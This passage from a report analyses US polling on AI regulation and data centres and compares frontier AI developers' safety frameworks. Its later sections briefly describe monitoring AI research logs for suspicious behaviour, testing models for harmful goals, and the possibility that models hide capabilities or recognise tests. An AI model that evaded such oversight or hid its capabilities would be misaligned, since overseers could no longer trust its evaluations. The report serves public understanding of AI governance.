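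The main reply to Converse is that people with stable attitudes can give unstable answers. *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) traces this argument to a 1975 article by Achen. Someone whose real view lies between "too little" and "about right" may choose one in March and the other in July without having changed their mind. Vague questions and careless reading also make answers unstable.

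Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tested the reply by averaging people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Errors in single answers then largely cancel out, and people's preferences turned out to be much more stable than single questions suggested. A standard formula shows how fast the improvement comes. If answers to one question correlate at r between two waves, the average of k similar questions correlates at

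k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

provided that the errors are independent of one another. With r = 0.55, the average of ten questions reaches 0.92. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* found stable preferences in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, including among people with little political knowledge.

The dispute continues. People's answers to a single question about which party they identify with are about as stable as scores on scales built from 25 questions, which is hard to explain if single questions are noisy. Perhaps people know their party better than they know their views on most policies.

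It is uncertain which account fits AI better, because Annenberg asked only one question about regulation in both waves, and the AI Policy Institute asked eight about oversight but in only one survey. The institute found majorities on all eight, so it is unlikely that careless answers to any one question produced the result, but the same people might not give those answers again. AI is also a newer subject than the economy, and people have had less time to form a settled view.

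### How strongly, and about what

People feel more strongly about data centres than about safeguards against catastrophic risk. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. By summer, 72% of opponents were strongly opposed. In Verasight's polls, the share of supporters who felt strongly was 62% for publishing safety-test results, 56% for a federal power to block a risky system and 54% for a pause. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which some lukewarm opponents probably chose, so the true gap may be smaller.

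Over those months, the share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. The backlash against data centres therefore seems to have grown without a rise in general pessimism about AI.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August 2026 opposed data centres in their community. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. Of these reasons, only distrust of AI and its industry is close to the subject of safeguards, and it covers much more than fear of catastrophe.

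How much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which pollsters call salience, also depends on the form of the question. Three polls from around October 2026 illustrate this:

- When AP-NORC asked registered voters to rate possible tasks for the next Congress, about four in ten called new laws on AI a high priority, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs.
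- When Navigator asked people to pick five issues for the president and Congress, 21% included AI and 61% included inflation and the cost of living.
- When NBC News asked for the single most important issue facing the country, 3% named AI data centres, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes.

AI looks like a major concern in the first poll and a marginal one in the third because voters can rate many things as important but have only one first choice.

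AI is nevertheless quickly becoming a higher priority for the public. In Navigator's series, the share who put AI among their five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about the same as for crime and taxes. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) described the September figure as still far below those for living costs and jobs.

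In the exit poll for the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. As in AP-NORC's question, respondents rated issues individually, so a voter could give several issues the same rating. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not voters' most crucial issue, although large majorities opposed having one in their community. Voters also had no way to separate the danger of powerful AI models from the price of electricity in their answers, so the poll is good evidence that data centres mattered in the election but poor evidence that catastrophic risk did.

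Local votes are further evidence of this. Voters in different parts of the country decided 41 ballot measures related to data centres, most of them for bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning. The side opposed to data centres won 39 by Reason's count and 40 by Talking Points Memo's. These results are stronger evidence than a poll, because a community that blocks a data centre gives up jobs and tax revenue. But banning a data centre is very different from requiring safety tests for the models that run in it.

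Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres by then. Talking Points Memo's researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. That does not show that the issue changed votes, since people who had already turned against Republicans for other reasons may have come to dislike data centres because President Trump promotes them.

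Navigator's October poll offers the best evidence that people give some weight to catastrophic risk in its own right. Asked for their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% of respondents chose its impact on safety and security, compared with 35% each for its impact on the economy and on society. But Navigator's description of the safety and security option ranged from scams and cyberattacks to dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so some respondents may have chosen it because of familiar problems like scams.

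### Could the parties split over AI?

People with weak opinions on a new subject often follow their party's leaders, so a majority shared by both parties can break up quickly once those leaders take opposite sides. The Pulse of NH reported that by autumn 2026 President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown.

The parties have changed places on worry about AI. In Pew's surveys from 2021 onwards, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the two were level, at 50% and 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In October 2026, Navigator found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. Labow reports a larger gap, of 22 points, on the pace of AI development. Because the questions differ, the exact size of the shift is unknown,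 but its direction is clear, and it came around the time the White House changed hands.

The parties have not moved apart on regulation. In Annenberg's panel, the share who said there was "too little" regulation rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed slightly. Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The Republican majorities are small enough that a determined campaign by the president might reverse them.

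Even if the parties split, most adults would probably still say that the government does too little. Republicans made up about 39% of Annenberg's summer sample, so if the share of them saying "too little" fell by 20 points, to 38%, the national figure would fall by about 8 points, to 60%. But a split would end the agreement between the parties, which matters for passing laws in Congress.

The effect of party cues also depends on what leaders say. In May 2026, 90% of Trump voters supported vetting AI systems when the question called it a White House proposal. A president who can win that much support for testing can perhaps also reduce it, though neither party has a clear lead on the issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% Republicans. Annenberg's first wave asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight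 subjects better or worse than Trump as president. AI regulation had the largest share who expected no difference, at 24%, compared with 7% for immigration. Yet 73% of Democrats said she would have done better on AI and 68% of Republicans said worse, so many people take their party's side when a question names the politicians.

Trump's support for data centres is the nearest thing to a test of his influence on opinion about AI, and it has not persuaded his party. Republican opposition to a local data centre rose from 39% to 54% in Annenberg's panel between spring and summer. A CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found that even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home and 29% supported one. These supporters were closer to the president on AI development itself. Nearly 55% wanted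 companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. People who live near a data centre can see its drawbacks for themselves, whereas most people know about the risks of advanced models only from what others say. Party leaders therefore probably have more influence over opinion on a pause than on local data centres.

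## How much do respondents know, and does learning more change their minds?

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, and a growing majority feel that they understand it. Tests suggest they know less than they feel they do, and daily users score barely better than everyone else. It is less clear how this lack of knowledge affects their opinions on safeguards, because researchers have mostly measured what people know about chatbots, and knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't help people judge who should test it for bioweapons risks.

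### Awareness, confidence and tested knowledge

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 78% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in spring 2026. By summer the share was 76%. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of respondents to a February 2026 Pew survey had heard a lot about AI and another 48% had heard a little. In 2022, 26% had heard a lot, but Pew introduced the question that year with a short description of AI.

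Gottfried and colleagues also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. In the coded answers (Pew Research Center, 2026), 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Worries about AI escaping human control are largely about systems that act on their own, so few people seem to think first of the kind of AI that raises these worries. However, chatbots and agents often run on the same models, and a person who thinks first of ChatGPT may still know that AI has other uses.

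Some people give an opinion on regulating AI without having heard of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 19% of those who had not used AI in the past month said they had heard nothing at all about it, but only 2% of these non-users did not answer whether the government had done too little to regulate it. At least 17% of non-users therefore gave an opinion on regulating AI after saying they had heard nothing about it. Among all adults the share could be as low as 4%, too small to matter for a result of 68%.

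People are becoming more confident in their knowledge of AI. Gallup found that 68% of respondents called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about it in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier. In Gallup's separate series with Bentley University, the share rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* shows that people's ratings of their own knowledge can be unreliable. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults from an opt-in sample, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, respondents averaged 48% correct, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. If "not sure" was also an option, the score is weaker evidence of ignorance, since someone who chose it for four statements and got six of the other eight right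 would also score 50%. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

People do better on the errors they meet in ordinary use. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a web survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, in which 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 66% agreed that AI may get a fact wrong. But agreeing was the right response to both statements, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised the scores. Scores varied more when the right response was to disagree. While 68% rejected the claim that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up, only 51% rejected the claim that AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written, and 49% rejected the claim that it makes things up only when someone misuses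 it.

The same survey asked whether generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side. Someone who agrees has reason to fear criminals with a powerful model but little reason to fear the model itself. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 84% of likely voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful. If both figures held for the same population, at least a quarter of it would believe both things. The two beliefs are compatible, because today's systems could be obedient and later ones not, but many respondents may never have considered them together.

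### Do people know what developers already do?

Frontier developers test their own models, publish safety frameworks and in some cases let government experts examine a model before its release. It is unclear how many Americans know this. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute told its respondents about some of these practices without asking whether they already knew. One question began with the statement that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to test the most advanced models before release. Another described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and mentioned its recent agreements with several companies. After reading this description and an argument from each side, 64% wanted Congress to give CAISI a basis in law, 17% did not and 20% were unsure. Among independents,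 29% were unsure.

Respondents who don't know that companies already test their models may think the choice is between compulsory testing and no testing. Learning about current practice could lead some people to decide that a law is unnecessary, and others to support one more readily because it would cost the companies little. A split-sample experiment that described current practice to only half the respondents would show which effect is stronger.

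The order of the institute's questions provides a weaker test of whether learning more changes people's minds. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had read about existing cooperation between government and companies just before choosing between voluntary and required review. They still preferred required review by 65% to 22%. ARI's poll of Republican voters also described voluntary testing by companies as an alternative, and 17% chose it. Majorities therefore seem to support compulsory testing even when they know that voluntary testing is possible. Neither poll told people which dangers the companies test for or what they do when a model fails, so the results don't show what respondents think of the tests that companies run now.

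### Do people who use AI more want fewer rules?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it from once to a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The table shows the results for June and July 2026.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 53% | 76% | 91% |
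| Expect AI to have a negative impact on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact, but only 8 points less likely to say the government had done too little. The second difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it may be due to chance. In spring, 70% of light users and 60% of heavy users said "too little", a gap unlikely to arise by chance. Party does not explain this gap, since about a third of both Democrats and Republicans were heavy users.

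Heavy users who disagree with the majority mostly think current regulation is about right, and they are less likely than non-users to say there is too much. Demand for rules does not track awareness either. Among people under 30, 89% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 74% said there was too little regulation, compared with 69% and 70% of people aged 65 and over.

The Washington AI Network, a forum for government and industry, found a much sharper divide in its *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Morning Consult interviewed 1,501 adults online in late May and asked whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, their member of Congress or the head of an AI company. Overall, respondents preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, and 40% were not sure. The 18% who use AI several times a day preferred the company head by 44% to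 34%.

If this result is right, the most frequent users want rules but would rather have the industry shape them. One reason for caution is that two thirds of the network's heavy users supported a data centre in their area, but only 17% of Annenberg's did. The network defines heavy use more strictly, and its group has only about 270 people, with a margin of roughly 6 points, but these factors cannot explain a gap of about 50 points. Bogus respondents could explain part of it, since they would claim to use AI constantly and also approve of whatever the survey mentioned next. Annenberg's randomly recruited panel has much less of this problem. Another reason is that sponsors of the network's annual gala include AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, although its finding that only 13% of the public trust AI company heads "a lot" is unfavourable to them.

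Even a reliable gap between users and non-users would not show how knowledge affects opinion, because daily users in the Rutgers survey knew no more than other people, though they felt much better informed. They may differ from non-users mainly because people who like AI use it more. Daily users were also about as likely as adults overall to describe themselves as worried about AI (48%, compared with half).

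Education is another rough stand-in for knowledge, and the results are similar. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48% of both college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education put AI in the top two of five levels of risk to society. Graduates were more likely than the less educated group to expect large benefits (28% compared with 21%) and to support industry funding for AI research (61% compared with 39%).

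### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report finds that 69% of experts and 21% of the public expect economic benefits, and that 56% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for software developers. In February 2026, 16% of the adults interviewed by Gottfried and colleagues expected a positive effect on society over the same period. These questions measure expectations about AI's effects, not support for safeguards. An expert can expect AI to make the country richer and still want outsiders to test it.

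The gap on catastrophe is harder to measure. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures, so there is no single expert view to compare with what the public knows. In the same year hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 voters that July, 70% agreed. The signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show what share of experts would agree.

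### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the same people's opinions before and after an hour-long discussion of catastrophic AI risk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

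About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. Each person picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

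| Had heard or read about the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The shift among newcomers is much clearer, but it does not necessarily mean that they came closer to the truth. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they had read. Afterwards, newcomers tended to give higher estimates than people who had studied the subject. If the event had only given newcomers the information that the others already had, the two groups would probably have ended up with similar estimates. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points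 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both surveys. Their average estimate before the talk was already three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted, and the main speaker is one of its two authors. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The result is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can make interested newcomers more worried, but it cannot be generalised to the public.

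Kestin and Soares asked attendees whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but did not ask about safeguards. The share who agreed started at 93%, which left almost no room for a rise, and ended at 96%. Someone who raised their estimate of the risk from 50% to 70% may already have wanted strict rules.

Using AI and hearing arguments about its dangers seem to be associated with opposite opinions. Heavy users are less pessimistic than non-users, while the Harvard newcomers became more pessimistic. A finding that "informed" people hold a certain view therefore means little unless we know what informed them. A deliberative poll deals with this problem by having a representative group answer the same questions before and after reading and discussing balanced material that advocates of both sides have agreed on. Using a representative group also avoids a self-selected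 audience.

Ordinary polls sometimes give respondents information halfway through, with mixed results. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of January 2025, arguments for and against cybersecurity standards hardly changed support for them. In the Washington AI Network's poll, opposition to data centres fell from 47% to 24% and support rose from 34% to 50% after respondents read about a package of local benefits, including lower electricity bills, 500 jobs and money for schools. But the package makes a data centre a better offer, so people could change their answer without having learned anything.

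### Should uninformed preferences count?

Poll questions about AI testing and vetoes concern a technical subject, and the evidence suggests that most respondents know little about it. A sceptic can argue that policymakers should therefore give these polls little weight, because respondents' preferences might reverse if they learned the relevant facts. Such a reversal is much less certain than the lack of knowledge, since support for more regulation is high among both AI users and non-users and persists when pollsters include counterarguments in their questions.

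The argument is strongest when the question is how dangerous a capability is. Finding out whether a model can give someone substantial help in making a biological weapon takes virologists and careful tests. The finding that 73% of adults see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems is evidence of what they fear, but a security engineer can't learn anything about the systems from it.

Deciding who should check a model, and who may refuse to let it out, calls for a different kind of judgement. A simple rule for releasing a model is

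release if B > p × H

where B is the benefit of releasing it now, p the probability that it enables a catastrophe and H the harm if that happens. Suppose experts put the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people at 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths. Better tests might show that the chance is 1 in 10,000, which makes it 10. Expertise is what moves the estimate from 100 to 10. It does not settle how many expected deaths a few months' earlier access to a useful product is worth, or whether the company that earns money from the release should be the one to decide. People who could not explain how a model works know what a conflict of interest is, and they already expect someone other than the manufacturer to approve a medicine.

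The public seems to make a similar distinction. Respondents to Eom and colleagues' survey would give 57% of the public debate on AI policy to science and 42% to the public's values. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, adults put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations at the top, with technology companies fourth. In the Washington AI Network's poll, 54% had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public. People who answer this way want experts with no stake in the product to do the testing, so following their preference would not mean putting technical judgements to a vote.

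Defenders of the sceptical view can reasonably reply that the choice of inspector also depends on facts. A government veto protects people only if officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, the state can hire and keep people with that skill, and developers do not simply move the work abroad. Suppose a voter supports the veto because she assumes that officials can recognise a dangerous model. If they cannot, the veto would delay harmless models and let harmful ones through, defeating her purpose. Regulators also have interests of their own, such as avoiding blame. Few respondents are likely to have weighed any of this, and many are unsure when questions become specific. In Annenberg's spring survey, 33% of adults and 42% of non-users were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI.

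The counterargument is that, where no law applies, discounting the public's view leaves the decision with the developer rather than a neutral expert. The developer is well informed but has a large financial interest in the result, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. The public would also bear much of the harm from a mistake, and democracies do not usually make people pass a test before their views on medicines, aircraft or nuclear power count.

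The polls deserve different weight on different decisions. Respondents' lack of technical knowledge is a poor reason to dismiss a large, stable majority against letting a developer be the only judge of its own product. But it does mean that their views on the design of the review, such as whether it should resemble drug approval or which office should run it, deserve little weight. Some measures need hardly any technical knowledge to assess. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 69% supported and 14% opposed a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks to the government. Before answering, respondents read the objection that employees might leak trade secrets and the supporters' argument that these employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of the problems.

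## What safeguards have frontier developers promised, and what does the law require?

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers promise a lot of testing but little outside control. Their own staff run most of the tests, their own executives decide on release, and several developers reserve the right to relax their rules if competitors do not follow similar ones.

Lawmakers have made some of these promises legal requirements. Developers that offer their most capable models in the European Union must test them, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. But neither the European Union nor California, New York or Illinois requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

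### Seven questions about the frameworks

Developers revise their safety frameworks often, so the date of each version matters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the OpenAI column in the table describes rules that the company intended to change. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

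| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous capabilities does the company track? | help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control |
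| What happens at a threshold? | fixed protections for known weapons; elsewhere, planned safeguards and a published risk analysis | "High": safeguards before release; "Critical": safeguards during development too | stronger security against theft and a documented case for safety |
| Who tests? | own staff, with outsiders where the company thinks fit | own staff, with outsiders in some cases | own staff, with outsiders in some cases |
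| Who decides on release? | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | internal governance bodies |
| What does the company publish? | a risk report every three to six months, with redactions | findings on capabilities and safeguards with major releases | findings on major models; it aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not contained |
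| When would it stop? | it must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all close rivals are safe | at "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards | it may put release or development on hold |
| May it relax the rules because of a competitor? | yes | yes, on conditions | yes, in its 2025 wording |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all check whether their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and whether they speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy has none. Anthropic still limited access to Claude Mythos, its model that finds and exploits security holes, so a developer can act on a danger that its framework does not list.

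Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it gives significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. It reaches the higher one if a team with millions of dollars could use it to develop new weapons instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The higher threshold covers only weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

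For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections, which include filters, security against theft, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For the higher threshold, it promises to apply equally strong protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including adopting security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by the leading cyber powers.

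Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework on April 17, 2026, so that it can act before a model reaches one of its higher "critical" levels. The company assesses any model that reaches a tracked level and applies proportionate safeguards. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard builds on RAND's second security level and adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. It is still below the level that Anthropic recommends for its most serious thresholds but does not promise to reach unilaterally.

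Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which predates its current models, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta commits to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it cannot reduce the risk. If a model would help substantially but not enough to make the attack possible, Meta says it will keep the model in house until it has reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" gives Meta much the same latitude as a clause about competitors, because the commitment to stop does not cover a model that offers no more help than a rival's.

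xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it is unusual in setting numerical limits. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information in xAI's tests, and it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a published test of honesty. These limits concern how a model behaves, so a very capable model passes if it usually refuses. Someone who could try twenty different requests, each with an independent 5% chance of success, would get at least one answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a low average rate is weak protection against a persistent attacker.

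METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve cover accountability and updates to the policy. Nine state how often the company will test, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only seven cover elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless. xAI is missing from the last three groups. The counts are a better guide to what the policies mention than to how strict they are, because a policy can be counted as having a halting condition even if that condition hardly ever applies.

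### From a measurement to a release

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has produced the best-documented case so far of how a developer gets from a test result to a decision. Anthropic chose this capability because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers on very quickly. The company will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, and the following conditions hold:

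- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering has plausibly caused much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

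Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, so that the "effective" scale of training grows 9-fold. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the output of each researcher would not be enough, since twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

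On July 8, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress but other factors, such as a chip shortage, halved it, the threshold would no longer count as met. Anthropic reasoned that progress at this unchanged overall rate might well continue without speeding up. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". But a company held back by a chip shortage would still depend heavily on AI for its research, and its progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended.

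Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Anthropic gave METR a private version, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, compared with the threshold of 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

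A reasonable change of method could easily produce a difference that small, so the result depended on the judgement of the people interpreting the figures. Anthropic was also entitled to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It could not publish the underlying evidence, including some forecasts for future models, so other researchers can't check the calculation.

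On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, which accompanied its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

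Under the policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to allow development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

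If Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 itself met the threshold, the policy would not have barred its release. At this threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test systematically whether its models have harmful goals, and try harder to break its own safeguards. It must also publish its findings and submit them to at least one external reviewer. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it.

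Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly after receiving an almost complete report. In its November announcement, Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming any model that crosses it, so whether a review is now required depends on how the company interprets its own policy.

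Anthropic's publications are nevertheless detailed. The August report presents its argument on sabotage as numbered claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists the argument's weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Outside experts can challenge a specific claim more easily than a general assurance that a model is safe.

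### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough from the policy's thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required stronger safeguards were already in place. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The promise depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

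Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are not firm commitments, and the company grades itself on them.

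The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose Anthropic accounts for 40% of all use of powerful models and its competitors for 60%, and that the competitors' models are three times as dangerous per use. If one unit of use at Anthropic carries a risk of 1, the total is

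0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2

If Anthropic stops and all its users switch to competitors, the total risk rises to 3. If only a quarter of them switch, it falls to 0.775 × 3 ≈ 2.3. In this example, a pause reduces the total risk as long as fewer than a third of the users switch. In general, the critical share equals the risk per use of Anthropic's models divided by that of its competitors' models. The argument against pausing is therefore strong if customers can easily go elsewhere and competitors are much less careful. It is weaker when a new model offers something no competitor can supply, since users have nothing equally dangerous to switch to. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause could slow the race by giving competitors less reason to hurry.

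Anthropic's other reason is that nobody can specify years in advance which tests will reveal a danger and which safeguards will contain it. The company had already had trouble with this. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its old threshold for automated research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models.

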